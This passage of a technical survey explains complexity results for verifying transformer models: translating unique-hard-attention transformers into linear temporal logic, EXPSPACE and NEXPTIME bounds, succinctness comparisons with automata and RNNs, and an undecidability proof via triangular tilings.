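The rewriting works only if a UHAT computes with a limited set of numbers. Its weights can be arbitrary fractions and its input can have any length, but Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that every number it stores can be written with polynomially many bits in the size of the UHAT's description.

Let $D$ be a common denominator of all the fractions in the description. An attention layer multiplies stored numbers by weights and adds the results, so if the numbers before the layer have the common denominator $d$, the numbers after it have the common denominator $D \cdot d$. ReLU steps don't change the common denominator. After $m$ attention layers, $D^{m+1}$ is therefore a common denominator for all the numbers. With $D = 10$ and 50 layers, this is $10^{51}$, which takes 170 bits. The numerators also grow by a limited number of bits per layer.

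Scores look like an exception. A score multiplies stored numbers with each other, so it has about twice as many bits as they do. If each layer passed its scores on to the next, the lengths could double 50 times, which is a factor of about $10^{15}$. But a UHAT uses scores only to choose a position, and then it copies that position's vector as it stands. (In softmax attention the scores do enter the output, through the weights, so this argument doesn't carry over.)

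If every number has at most $p$ bits and every vector has $R$ coordinates, at most $2^{pR}$ different vectors can occur. An algorithm can list them all in exponential time.

### Linear temporal logic

An LTL formula is true or false at each position of a word. The simplest formula, $Q_a$, is true where the symbol is $a$. Larger formulas combine smaller ones using *and*, *or*, *not* and two temporal operators. The formula $\varphi\,\mathbf{S}\,\psi$, read "$\varphi$ since $\psi$", is true at a position if $\psi$ is true at some earlier position and $\varphi$ is true at every position strictly between the two. The operator $\mathbf{U}$ ("until") does the same for later positions. The shorthand $\mathbf{P}\varphi$ means $\varphi$ is true at some earlier position.

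A formula accepts a word if it is true at the last position. For instance, $Q_\# \wedge (Q_b\,\mathbf{S}\,Q_\#)$ accepts the words that end in # and have an earlier # with only $b$'s in between.

### Turning a layer into formulas

For every layer $\ell$ and every possible vector $v$, the algorithm writes a formula $\varphi_v^\ell$ that is true exactly at the positions where layer $\ell$ outputs $v$. For the embedding, this formula lists the symbols that the embedding maps to $v$. For a ReLU step, it lists the vectors that ReLU turns into $v$.

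Attention takes more work. Suppose a layer uses strict future masking and rightmost tie-breaking. Write $s(u,w)$ for the score that a position with vector $u$ gives to a position with vector $w$, and $C(u,w)$ for the output if it selects that position. Then $\varphi_v^{\ell+1}$ is

$$\bigvee_{C(u,w)=v}\varphi_u^\ell\wedge\Big[\Big(\bigvee_{s(u,x)<s(u,w)}\varphi_x^\ell\Big)\;\mathbf{S}\;\Big(\varphi_w^\ell\wedge\neg\mathbf{P}\bigvee_{s(u,x)>s(u,w)}\varphi_x^\ell\Big)\Big]$$

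In words, the current position has some vector $u$, and an earlier position has some vector $w$, such that $u$ and $w$ together produce $v$. Every position between these two scores strictly lower than $w$, and no position before $w$ scores higher. The layer selects $w$ exactly when both scoring conditions hold. A separate clause covers the first position, which has no earlier position to attend to.

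We illustrate this with the three-letter transformer from the opening example, where $a \mapsto (1,8)$, $b \mapsto (0,2)$ and $c \mapsto (1,0)$. Only $a$ has a value above the threshold of 3.8, so the transformer accepts exactly when the last position selects an $a$. We now add strict future masking and break ties in favor of the rightmost position.

If the last symbol is $c$, its query is 1. Earlier $a$'s and $c$'s score 1, and earlier $b$'s score 0. The last position selects an $a$ if only $b$'s come after that $a$, so the formula is $Q_c \wedge (Q_b\,\mathbf{S}\,Q_a)$. The part with $\neg\mathbf{P}$ disappears because nothing scores higher than $a$. A last symbol $a$ gives the same condition. If the last symbol is $b$, its query is 0 and all earlier positions tie at 0, so the rightmost one wins. No vector scores lower, which leaves an empty list on the left of $\mathbf{S}$. An empty list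 of alternatives is always false, written $\bot$, and $\bot\,\mathbf{S}\,Q_a$ is true only if the symbol immediately before is $a$. The complete translation is

$$\big((Q_a\vee Q_c)\wedge(Q_b\,\mathbf{S}\,Q_a)\big)\;\vee\;\big(Q_b\wedge(\bot\,\mathbf{S}\,Q_a)\big)$$

The word *abc* satisfies it, but *acbc* doesn't, because the $c$ in the second position interrupts the run of $b$'s and the transformer reads 0 from that $c$.

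The algorithm does all the arithmetic while writing the formula, computing the score for every pair of vectors. The formula records only which vectors outscore which others, not the weights or the scores themselves.

The formula changes slightly for other kinds of attention. With past masking, it uses $\mathbf{U}$ in place of $\mathbf{S}$. Without a mask, it distinguishes whether the selected position is current, earlier or later. Strict future masking with leftmost ties needs only $\mathbf{P}$, which is why the problem's complexity drops to NEXPTIME when every layer has this form.

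To get a formula about symbols, the algorithm substitutes each layer's formulas into those of the next layer. If $F$ is the set of numbers that can occur, each formula refers to at most $|F|^{O(R)}$ formulas from the layer below. Across $m$ layers this grows to $|F|^{O(Rm)}$, and since $|F|$ is at most exponential, the total is exponential too. The algorithm is impractical as it stands, because even vectors with two eight-bit coordinates can take 65,536 values, which makes about 4.3 billion pairs $(u,w)$ for a single layer.

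### What the route through B-RASP cost

Yang and colleagues had already translated UHATs into LTL by way of B-RASP, but their translation can produce a formula of doubly exponential size.

The first is their bound on the number of vectors. A position's output depends on its own vector and the one it copies, so each layer can at most roughly square the number of possible vectors. For an alphabet $\Sigma$, this gives up to $(|\Sigma|+1)^{2^k}-1$ vectors after $k$ layers. With two symbols, the bound is 8 vectors after one layer, 80 after two and about $10^{488}$ after ten. By this bound alone, the number of bits the B-RASP program needs per value would be exponential in the depth.

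The second step rewrites the score predicates. A score depends on two positions, but an LTL formula describes one position at a time, so Yang and colleagues write a separate attention line for every possible combination of the truth values that the score predicate uses at the current position. A predicate that uses 20 truth values there becomes about a million lines. When the number of truth values is itself exponential, the number of lines is doubly exponential.

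Such a formula would still make emptiness decidable, but the memory bound would be doubly exponential and wouldn't match the EXPSPACE lower bound. The direct translation avoids both steps because it uses the better bound on the length of numbers and fixes the current vector $u$ before comparing any scores.

### Testing the formula

A. Prasad Sistla and Edmund Clarke proved in 1985 that LTL satisfiability is NP-complete or PSPACE-complete, depending on which temporal operators are allowed (recounted in *The Complexity of Generalized Satisfiability for Linear Temporal Logic*, 2008). For the full logic, it is PSPACE-complete (Demri and Schnoebelen, *The Complexity of Propositional Linear Temporal Logics in Simple Cases*, 2002).

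A simple way to get the memory bound is to guess a word one symbol at a time. For each subformula, the algorithm keeps one bit that records whether the subformula is true at the current position. The bits at neighbouring positions constrain each other. For example, $\varphi\,\mathbf{S}\,\psi$ is true at a position exactly when, at the previous position, either $\psi$ is true or both $\varphi$ and $\varphi\,\mathbf{S}\,\psi$ are. The algorithm therefore needs to store only the bits for two neighbouring positions and a step counter. Savitch's theorem then gives a deterministic version.

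The same idea bounds the length of the shortest accepted word. With $s$ subformulas there are $2^s$ combinations of bits, so an accepted word longer than $2^s$ must pass through some combination twice. Removing the symbols between the two occurrences leaves a shorter accepted word. A satisfiable formula therefore always has a satisfying word of at most $2^s$ symbols.

For a UHAT, $s$ can be exponential in the size of the description, so the test uses exponential memory. This completes the proof that non-emptiness is in EXPSPACE. If the UHAT accepts any word, the shortest one can be doubly exponential in length. A search through all words in order of length could stop at this limit and report that the language is empty, but it would take triply exponential time, while the LTL test takes at most doubly exponential time. The LTL test never stores the word it is guessing, which might not fit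 in exponential memory.

### Equivalence

Bergsträßer and colleagues show that deciding whether two UHATs accept the same words is also EXPSPACE-complete.

For the lower bound, they need only the comparison with a UHAT that rejects every word, which turns any equivalence test into an emptiness test. For the upper bound, they translate two UHATs into formulas $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ and check whether the formulas are equivalent. This amounts to testing

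$$(\varphi_1\wedge\neg\varphi_2)\vee(\neg\varphi_1\wedge\varphi_2)$$

A word satisfies this formula exactly when one UHAT accepts it and the other rejects it. The UHATs are equivalent if no such word exists.

We can also reduce equivalence to emptiness without LTL. We build one UHAT that runs the two given ones in turn, on separate coordinates, and accepts if exactly one of their outputs is positive. It first turns each output $x$ into 1 if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The bound on denominators gives a number $d$, with polynomially many bits, such that every positive output is at least $1/d$. Then $\max(0, dx) - \max(0, dx-1)$ is 1 for every positive output and 0 for the others. If the two results are $f$ and $g$, the new UHAT outputs $\max(0, f-g) + \max(0, g-f)$.

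### A counter with $2^n$ bits

Some UHATs have a doubly exponential shortest accepted word. Bergsträßer and colleagues build them from a Turing machine that counts. For a given $n$, the machine writes $2^n$ zeros into its memory cells and repeatedly adds 1 to the binary number they form. It accepts when every cell contains a 1. To add 1, the head moves from left to right, turns each 1 into a 0, and stops once it has turned a 0 into a 1. For $n = 2$, the cells go through 0000, 1000, 0100, 1100 and so on to 1111, which is 16 values. For any $n$ there are $2^{2^n}$ values, so the machine runs for at least that many steps.

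The machine is small because it uses the same few rules for adding 1 for every $n$, along with an auxiliary $n$-bit counter to detect when it has written enough zeros. Translating the machine into tiles gives a puzzle of polynomial size with one row for each step of the run. The reduction from the hardness proof turns this puzzle into a UHAT of size polynomial in $n$ that accepts only complete records of the count. The shortest word it accepts therefore has at least $2^{2^n}$ symbols.

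The two exponentials have different origins. The UHAT uses short column numbers to check exponentially wide rows, so each row holds a number with exponentially many digits. The input word contains that number, so the UHAT never has to store it.

For $n = 6$, the shortest accepted word has at least $2^{64}$ symbols, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$. A computer reading a billion symbols per second would need about 585 years to read it. For $n = 8$, the length is at least $2^{256}$, or about $1.2 \times 10^{77}$, and the same computer would need more than $10^{60}$ years.

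Suppose that acceptance represents the forbidden output. A tester could try every prompt of up to a million symbols and see only rejections, just as with a UHAT that accepts nothing. Choosing prompts more cleverly wouldn't help, because every prompt that triggers the violation is too long to write down. The claim "this transformer never accepts" is still false, so a sound verifier must not certify it.

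A violation of this length can't occur in a model that takes at most a million symbols, so it makes sense to verify that model only on inputs within its limit, which is an easier problem. The theorem also concerns hand-constructed UHATs and does not establish whether training ever produces such counters.

### Succinctness

These long words also show how succinctly a UHAT can describe a language. Bergsträßer and colleagues measure the size of a description by the number of bits in its shortest encoding. One kind of description is exponentially more succinct than another if, for some infinite family of languages, the second kind needs at least about $2^{cm^d}$ bits whenever the first needs only $m$, where $c$ and $d$ are positive constants. For doubly exponential succinctness, the bound is $2^{2^{cm^d}}$. The gap need not exist for languages outside the family.

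Let $L_n$ be the language of the counting UHAT. To find how large another kind of description of $L_n$ must be, it is enough to know how long the shortest accepted word can be for a description of that kind of a given size.

A finite automaton has finitely many states and reads a word from left to right. If it accepts any word, it accepts one without visiting any state twice, so the shortest accepted word has fewer symbols than the automaton has states. An automaton for $L_n$ therefore has more than $2^{2^n}$ states, which makes UHATs doubly exponentially more succinct than finite automata.

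The shortest word satisfying an LTL formula with $s$ subformulas has length at most $2^s$. For a formula defining $L_n$, $2^s$ must be at least $2^{2^n}$, so the formula has at least $2^n$ subformulas and the gap is exponential.

A recurrent neural network (RNN) also reads from left to right, carrying a fixed-length list of numbers from one symbol to the next. If the list has $H$ numbers of $k$ bits each, the network has at most $2^{kH}$ possible states, so it is equivalent to an automaton of that size. For $L_n$, $kH$ must be at least $2^n$. The gap is therefore exponential for RNNs too, and also for state-space models, a newer family of networks that carry a fixed-size state. Bergsträßer and colleagues count each of the $k$ bits towards the size of the RNN, because otherwise a network that stores extremely long numbers could count as small.

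| Description | Limit on its shortest accepted word | Needed for $L_n$ | For $n = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite automaton with $s$ states | $s$ | over $2^{2^n}$ states | over $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ states |
| LTL formula with $s$ subformulas | $2^s$ | $2^n$ subformulas | about a million subformulas |
| RNN with $kH$ bits of state | $2^{kH}$ | $2^n$ bits | about a million bits |
| UHAT of size $s$ | doubly exponential in $s$ | size polynomial in $n$ | size polynomial in 20 |

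The advantage over RNNs comes from attention, which can look back at the previous row of the record instead of carrying it along.

### From LTL back to UHATs

There is no comparable loss in the other direction. Bergsträßer and colleagues show how to turn any LTL formula into a UHAT of polynomial size. For each subformula, the UHAT has one coordinate that is 1 at the positions where the subformula is true. *And*, *or* and *not* need only the arithmetic that the B-RASP translation uses.

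For $\varphi\,\mathbf{S}\,\psi$, each position attends to the latest earlier position where $\varphi$ is false or $\psi$ is true, and reads the truth value of $\psi$ there. Every position in between satisfies $\varphi$, since otherwise it would have been selected instead. If $\psi$ is true at the selected position, then $\varphi\,\mathbf{S}\,\psi$ is true. If $\psi$ is false there, $\varphi$ must be false too, so no earlier position can make $\varphi\,\mathbf{S}\,\psi$ true. If no position meets the attention condition, the result is 0. For example, when $Q_b\,\mathbf{S}\,Q_a$ is evaluated at the last position of *abc*, attention skips the $b$ and selects the $a$, so the result is 1.

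A UHAT therefore needs to be at most polynomially larger than an LTL formula for the same language, and it is sometimes exponentially smaller. Automata, however, can recognise some languages that no UHAT can, such as the set of words made of an even number of $a$'s. For languages that both can recognise, the best known translation from automata to LTL is exponential, so the resulting UHAT may be exponentially larger than the automaton.

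### The same questions for finite automata

For a deterministic finite automaton, in which the state and the next symbol determine the next state, both emptiness and equivalence can be tested in polynomial time. To test emptiness, an algorithm marks the starting state, then repeatedly marks every state reachable from a marked state by reading one symbol, until it finds no new ones. The language is empty if no accepting state is marked. To test equivalence, the algorithm runs two automata side by side and marks the reachable pairs of states, of which there are at most a million if each automaton has 1,000 states. The automata are equivalent if no marked pair combines an accepting state with a rejecting one.

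Converting a UHAT into an automaton first doesn't avoid the hardness. The marking algorithm is fast relative to the number of states, but an automaton for $L_6$ has more than $10^{19}$ states.

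## Softmax attention with fixed-width arithmetic: the NEXPTIME results

Deployed models use softmax attention and fixed-width arithmetic. Sälzer and colleagues study transformers with fixed-width arithmetic and either softmax or average hard attention. They prove that non-emptiness is in NEXPTIME when the positional encoding is periodic, and that it is still decidable but NEXPTIME-hard when positional encodings are arbitrary.

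### Cutting a long word

The first theorem follows from a short-word property. If such a transformer accepts any word, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the transformer's size. An algorithm can guess such a word and run the transformer on it in time polynomial in their combined size.

The property holds because each layer of these transformers contains few different vectors. The positional encoding repeats with period $p$, and a position's phase is its place within the period. Two positions with the same symbol and phase start with the same vector. Without a mask, every position attends to the whole word, so these two positions also have the same attention scores and output, and their vectors stay equal in every layer. For an alphabet $\Sigma$, each layer therefore contains at most $|\Sigma| \cdot p$ different vectors, however long the word is.

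Longer words therefore only lead to longer sums. A softmax head (one of several attention computations a layer can run in parallel) adds up $e^{\text{score}}$ over all positions to get a denominator, then adds up the weighted values. With $b$ bits per number, a running total can take at most $2^b$ values. We read the word from left to right and record all the running totals after every $p$ symbols. In a long enough word, two of these records are identical, and we can delete everything between them. This removes a whole number of periods, so the later symbols keep their phases, and each sum continues from the same value as before. Every head ends with the same result, so the verdict doesn't change.

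For average hard attention, the deletion must not remove the only top-scoring position, so the proof protects one copy of each distinct block of $p$ symbols in the word and deletes only between protected copies.

For example, suppose a head gives every position the score 0, so each symbol adds $e^0 = 1$ to the denominator, and numbers have three bits and run from 0 to 7. If overflowing sums stay at the maximum, the total stays at 7 from the seventh symbol on. If they wrap around, the total repeats every 8 symbols. With a period of 6, the total and the phase repeat together every 24 symbols, so we can delete 24 symbols at a time.

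With $L$ layers, $H$ heads per layer and $D$ coordinates per vector, a record contains at most $L \cdot H \cdot |\Sigma| \cdot p \cdot (D+1)$ numbers. A toy model with two layers, one head per layer, two symbols, a period of 4, four coordinates and eight-bit numbers has records of 80 numbers, or 640 bits, so there are up to $2^{640} \approx 10^{192}$ different records. Sälzer and colleagues use a looser bound of $2^{|T|^6}$ blocks, where $|T| = |\Sigma| + L + H + D + p + b$ is the size of the transformer. For the toy model, $|T| = 21$, so the exponent $|T|^6$ is about 86 million. This bound is enough to prove membership in NEXPTIME, but testing all words up to that length is infeasible.

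Their proof differs slightly from this one. They compare the weights that the model would compute if the word ended at each point, and infer that the denominators are equal when the weights are. With rounding, however, two different denominators can give the same weight. Comparing the running totals, as this proof does, avoids this problem and keeps the bound exponential, provided that the hardware adds from left to right.

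Under the same proviso, the records give a PSPACE upper bound on non-emptiness for this class, which is better than the NEXPTIME bound Sälzer and colleagues claim in their theorem. An algorithm can guess the vector of every symbol and phase in every layer, along with the final denominators. It then guesses the word one symbol at a time, updates the running totals, and checks at the end that they agree with its guesses. This takes only polynomial space because the algorithm never stores the word, and everything it does store has polynomial size.

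### Why hardness needed richer encodings

The size $|T|$ includes the values of the period and the bit width, not the number of digits needed to write them, so a period of a million adds a million to the size. If $|T|$ included only the number of binary digits in the period (20 for a million), the exponent in the bound could be exponential in $|T|$, and the bound would be doubly exponential.

This convention also blocks the obvious hardness proof. Sälzer and colleagues start from a tiling puzzle on a triangle whose side length $n$ is written in binary. A solution has about $n^2/2$ tiles, and the transformer has to reject every longer word. With a periodic encoding, it seems able to detect that a word is too long only if the period is longer than the solution. For $n = 1{,}000{,}000$, which takes 20 binary digits, the period would have to be about 500 billion, and a polynomial-time reduction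 can't produce a transformer of that size. Any NEXPTIME-hardness proof for periodic encodings would also show that PSPACE equals NEXPTIME, because the PSPACE algorithm covers these encodings.

The second theorem drops periodicity. Each position now receives its own number $i$ and the sum $0 + 1 + \dots + i$, from which the transformer computes the row and column of each tile. By the paper's formula, 121 bits per number are enough for $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ if there are at most $n$ tile types. The transformer rejects any word that contains the first position number beyond a complete solution. The arithmetic saturates at a much larger value, so this number occurs at most once in any word. Like the paper's other hardness proofs, this one uses average hard attention, not softmax.

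The problem remains decidable because a $b$-bit position counter has at most $2^b$ values. After at most $2^b$ positions, the encodings either repeat or stay constant, so we can shorten long words as before. But there may now be $2^b$ phases with separate running totals, so the counting argument gives only a doubly exponential bound on their length. The algorithm that guesses one symbol at a time would need exponential memory, which puts the problem in EXPSPACE. No one has shown whether it is also in NEXPTIME.

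### Why this is consistent with EXPSPACE-hardness

The NEXPTIME upper bound and the EXPSPACE lower bound for UHATs concern different models:

| | NEXPTIME upper bound | EXPSPACE-hardness |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | softmax or average hard | unique hard |
| Mask | none | strict future |
| Ties | share the weight equally | rightmost wins |
| Positional encoding | periodic | none |
| Size | adds up symbols, layers, heads, coordinates, period and bit width | bits in the shortest description |

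Neither kind of model can recognize every language the other can. An encoding with period 2 lets a model check whether a word has even length, which no UHAT can do. A UHAT with strict future masking and rightmost tie-breaking can read the previous symbol, whereas an unmasked model with a short period can't generally determine which symbol comes just before another.

The difference in size measures explains little, because the UHATs in the hardness proof use very short numbers and no positional encoding, so they would count as small under either measure.

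The mask matters much more. In the tiling word, each separator computes its column number from the bits to its left, so the separators hold $2^N$ different vectors. Without a mask, all separators with the same phase hold the same vector, and a model with a short period can't distinguish exponentially many columns. But a mask alone isn't enough for EXPSPACE-hardness, because the UHAT must also find the latest cell with a given column number, which depends on how it breaks ties.

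### Leftmost and rightmost selection

Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that non-emptiness is in NEXPTIME for UHATs in which every layer uses strict future masking and breaks ties by choosing the leftmost position. The same holds for strict past masking with rightmost tie-breaking when the model's output is read at the first position.

The proof uses the translation to LTL. If the current position has the vector $u$, the leftmost rule selects an earlier position with vector $w$ exactly when this formula is true:

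$$\mathbf{P}\Big(\varphi_w\wedge\neg\mathbf{P}\bigvee_{s(u,x)\ge s(u,w)}\varphi_x\Big)\;\wedge\;\neg\mathbf{P}\bigvee_{s(u,x)>s(u,w)}\varphi_x$$

Here $w$ occurs at an earlier position, no position before it scores as high, and no other visible position scores higher. The formula needs only the operator $\mathbf{P}$ ("at some earlier position"). Rightmost selection also needs $\mathbf{S}$, to express that every position after the selected one scores lower.

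Satisfiable formulas whose only temporal operator is $\mathbf{P}$ have short satisfying words. If $\mathbf{P}$ occurs $s$ times in such a formula, any satisfying word can be shortened to at most $s + 1$ symbols by keeping only its last position and, for each subformula $\mathbf{P}\psi$, the first position where $\psi$ is true, if there is one. The shorter word still satisfies the formula because each $\mathbf{P}\psi$ keeps its truth value at the remaining positions, since its first witness is kept and deleting positions adds no witnesses. For example, *010101r* satisfies $Q_r \wedge \mathbf{P}(Q_1 \wedge \mathbf{P}Q_0)$ and shortens to *01r*. For full LTL, the corresponding bound is exponential in the length of the formula.

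For a UHAT with leftmost ties, the formula can be exponentially longer than the UHAT's description, so the shortest accepted word is at most exponentially long. An algorithm can guess this word and run the UHAT on it. *Unique Hard Attention* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2025) had already translated these UHATs into LTL with only $\mathbf{P}$, but its formulas can be doubly exponentially long, which is too long for a NEXPTIME bound.

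The word *010101r* also shows what leftmost selection misses. Let 0 and 1 stand for values written to memory, and let *r* be an instruction to return the latest value. One rightmost layer can read the symbol just before *r*, which is 1. Now take a UHAT with three leftmost layers, and compare this word with *0101010r*, where the right answer is 0. The table gives the same letter to positions that must have the same vector:

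| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Before the first layer | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |
| After one layer | C | D | E | F | E | F | E |
| After two layers | G | H | I | J | K | L | K |

Under the leftmost rule, the result depends only on a position's own vector and on the order in which different vectors first appear before it. After one layer, positions 3, 5 and 7 have the same vector, because each holds a 0 and comes after both A and B. After two layers, positions 5 and 7 have the same vector for the same reason. In every row, the vector at position 7 also appears earlier. The *r* therefore ends up with the same vector in both words, and the UHAT can't give the right answer for both. With more layers, the same failure occurs at longer words. A UHAT with $L$ layers can't distinguish $2L$ alternating values followed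 by *r* from $2L + 1$ followed by *r*, so with 50 layers the failure starts at 100 values.

The reduction from tilings needs rightmost ties for the same reason.

### What is proved for softmax with a causal mask

Language models that generate text use a causal mask, which prevents each position from attending to later ones. The short-word proof for unmasked models doesn't cover masked models, because positions with the same symbol and phase can attend to different parts of the word and so have different vectors.

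Jiaoda Li and Ryan Cotterell proved in 2025 that fixed-precision softmax transformers with future masking and no positional encoding recognise exactly the languages definable by LTL formulas whose only temporal operator is $\mathbf{P}$. They proved the same for average hard attention. Jerad and colleagues proved it for UHATs with strict future masking that break ties by choosing the leftmost position. So these three kinds of transformer recognise the same languages, while rightmost UHATs recognise more. Jerad and colleagues therefore argue that leftmost UHATs are the better abstraction of softmax models.

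Two models with equal expressive power can differ in complexity, because translating one into the other may greatly increase the size. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing size bounds. In its fixed-precision model, each position attends to itself and to earlier positions, and every attention weight is rounded down before averaging. With $s$ bits after the binary point, any weight below $2^{-s}$ becomes 0. If $s = 8$, attention spread evenly over 300 positions gives each a weight of 1/300, which is less than 1/256, so every weight becomes 0, and so does the average. Such a model can count occurrences of a symbol only up to a threshold. A formula with only $\mathbf{P}$ can express a threshold by nesting, as in "an earlier *a* that itself has an earlier *a*".

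For a transformer with $p$ bits of precision, $d$ coordinates and $L$ layers, Yang and colleagues construct an equivalent formula whose size is at most exponential in a polynomial of $p$, $d$ and $L$. The shortest accepted word is therefore at most exponentially long. If two such transformers are not equivalent, some word of at most exponential length is accepted by one and rejected by the other. Yang and colleagues count the precision in unary when they measure a transformer's size, as Sälzer and colleagues do.

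Some models need words of that length. Yang and colleagues describe a one-layer transformer with $p$ bits that accepts exactly the words with at least $2^p$ *a*'s. Rounding makes such thresholds possible. Suppose the model puts a start symbol before the word and divides its attention equally between that symbol and the *a*'s. With $k$ *a*'s, the start symbol gets the weight $1/(k+1)$, which rounds down to 0 once $k$ reaches $2^s$ (65,536 for $s = 16$).

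Non-emptiness is therefore in NEXPTIME for these models, since an algorithm can guess the word and run the transformer on it, although Yang and colleagues don't state their result this way. Non-equivalence is likewise in NEXPTIME. The best lower bound that follows from the same work is NP-hardness. A word over the symbols $x_1, \dots, x_n$ can encode an assignment to the variables of a Boolean formula by containing the symbols of the true ones, and a polynomial-size transformer can check whether the assignment satisfies the formula. Whether non-emptiness is also NEXPTIME-hard remains open.

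The abstract of the EXPSPACE paper uses the general term "fixed-precision transformers", but its proofs are about UHATs. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave the succinctness of fixed-precision softmax transformers to future work and cite Yang and colleagues for a first attempt. The exponential bound also rules out a direct extension of their lower bound. Some UHATs of polynomial size accept only words of at least $2^{2^n}$ symbols, but a fixed-precision softmax transformer of polynomial size, with a causal mask and no positional encoding, always accepts a far shorter word if it accepts any. If non-emptiness were EXPSPACE-hard for these softmax models, NEXPTIME and EXPSPACE would be equal.

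A later result suggests that the long counterexamples may have a simple structure. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) studies a counting language with the same expressive power as fixed-precision transformers. When two programs in this language differ, they differ on some word with a polynomial-size compressed description, just as "65,536 *a*'s" describes a long word briefly. A verifier could in principle search for compressed words instead. It isn't clear how much this helps with transformers, because the known translation from a transformer can produce an exponentially larger program, and Yang and colleagues leave open whether a polynomial translation exists.

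### Which side deployed models resemble

Without positional encodings, fixed-precision softmax transformers fall in the same class as leftmost UHATs. Deployed models have positional encodings, which can help them find recent symbols. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (2024) imitates rightmost tie-breaking by adding $j/(2n)$ to the score of position $j$ in a word of length $n$, so that the last of the tied positions scores highest. In a word of a million symbols, this separates the scores of neighbouring tied positions by only 0.0000005, so the number of bits has to grow with the length of the word.

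Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, avoid such tiny gaps by storing each position number in binary, one bit per coordinate. For any regular language and any maximum input length, they construct a softmax transformer that recognises the language up to that length, with depth and width that grow only logarithmically in the length. This includes languages that no UHAT recognises. They calculate that rounding activations and attention weights to a common 16-bit format is precise enough for contexts of up to about $10^{38}$ symbols.

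So within a fixed context length, softmax models of realistic precision can do more than leftmost UHATs. This doesn't make verifying them EXPSPACE-hard, because a model in this construction handles words of length at most exponential in its size, and the hardness proof needs words of doubly exponential length.

Trained models don't necessarily use everything their architecture can express. Jerad and colleagues cite experiments by Liu and others in which transformers struggled to return the most recently written symbol, as in the *r* example. They suggest that softmax's inability to find the rightmost match may explain this, and that encodings which favour recent symbols, such as ALiBi, work well partly because they approximate rightmost selection. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) calls it well established that transformers trained on short words generalise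 well to longer ones for the languages that fixed-precision transformers recognise. Yang and colleagues cite models trained on lengths up to 40 that still work at length 500, but note that performance always degrades at some greater length.

Most deployed language models combine softmax, a causal mask and a positional encoding. The theorems of Sälzer and colleagues assume no mask, and those of Yang and colleagues assume no positional encoding, so neither set covers this combination. Non-emptiness is still decidable if the position counter and all sums have $b$ bits and the hardware adds from left to right. The model then carries only finitely many running totals from one symbol to the next, so it is equivalent to a finite automaton. The model may need separate totals for each of exponentially many possible vectors, so the automaton can have doubly exponentially many states, but an algorithm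 that explores it one state at a time needs only exponential memory.

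## Arithmetic that grows with the input: undecidable cases

The decidable cases so far all depend on transformers producing a limited number of different values. Averaging in exact arithmetic removes that limit, because an average such as $1/n$ differs for every input length $n$.

Two papers use such averages to prove that non-emptiness is undecidable. The first proof needs positional encodings and average hard attention. The second uses softmax transformers that have no information about the order of the symbols.

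### A puzzle without a size limit

Both proofs ultimately rely on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program eventually stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can answer it for every program. Suppose an algorithm $H$ could. Then we could write a program $D$ that takes the text of any program $P$ and uses $H$ to find out whether $P$ halts when given its own text. $D$ then runs forever if $P$ would halt, and halts otherwise. Given its own text, $D$ would halt exactly when it doesn't halt, so $H$ can't exist.

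A filled grid of tiles can record a computation that halts. If the grid can be any size, an algorithm that decides whether a tiling puzzle has a solution would also solve the halting problem.

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, who also proved the NEXPTIME results for fixed-width arithmetic, use a triangular grid they call an octant, in which row 0 has one cell, row 1 has two, and so on. An instance of the tiling problem lists the tile types, the pairs allowed side by side, and the pairs allowed one above the other. It also specifies the tile in row 0 and the last tile of the final row. A solution becomes a word with one symbol per tile, written row by row from row 0, left to right.

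In a triangle, a tile's position in the word determines its row and column, but in a rectangle they also depend on the width, which could be any number. The UHAT proof avoided this problem by including column numbers in the word, but $N$-bit column numbers limit the width to $2^N$.

### Recovering row and column

The positional encoding gives position $i$ the number $i$, the running sum $T_i = 1 + 2 + \dots + i$, and a flag that is 1 at the first position and 0 elsewhere. The rows before row $r$ contain $T_r$ cells, so the row of position $i$ is the largest $r$ with $T_r \le i-1$, and its column is $i-1-T_r$.

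The first layer computes $1/r$. Position $i$ gives position $j$ the score $-\max(0,\, T_j-(i-1))$, which is 0 if $T_j \le i-1$ and negative otherwise. Positions 1 to $r$ tie for the highest score, so average hard attention averages their flags. Exactly one of these $r$ flags is 1, so their average is $1/r$.

The later layers need $r$ itself, but a ReLU network can't compute $r$ from $1/r$ for every $r$, because it computes a function with only finitely many linear pieces. The second layer therefore finds $r$ by giving each position $j$ the score $-\left|\,j\cdot\tfrac{1}{r}-1\,\right|$. The score is highest at $j=r$, where the layer reads $r$ and $T_r$.

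For position 9, the running sums 1, 3 and 6 are at most 8, and the next one, 10, is not. The first layer averages the flags of positions 1, 2 and 3 and gets $1/3$. The second layer finds position 3, because $3 \cdot \tfrac13 = 1$, and reads the numbers 3 and 6. The cell is in row 3 and column $8-6=2$.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
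| Running sum | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 21 | 28 | 36 | 45 | 55 |
| Row | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Column | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Same column, next row | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |

The first cell is an exception. No running sum is at most 0, so position 1 attends to the closest match, which is itself. The formulas as printed therefore put it in row 1. If the first layer also passes the flag on, the feed-forward network can subtract the flag to get row 0.

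### Checking the neighbours

The third layer has three heads. At position $i$, their targets are the previous position $i-1$, the next position $i+1$, and the cell in the same column of the next row, which is at $i+r+1$ because row $r$ has $r+1$ cells. Each head uses the score $-|\text{target}-j|$, which selects the position $j$ closest to its target.

If the target lies outside the word, the head selects the first or last position instead. Only the first position finds itself when it looks for its predecessor, and only the last finds itself when it looks for its successor. The feed-forward network uses this to recognise the two ends of the word. It then runs five tests and records a 1 for each one that fails:

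- the first position holds the required first tile;
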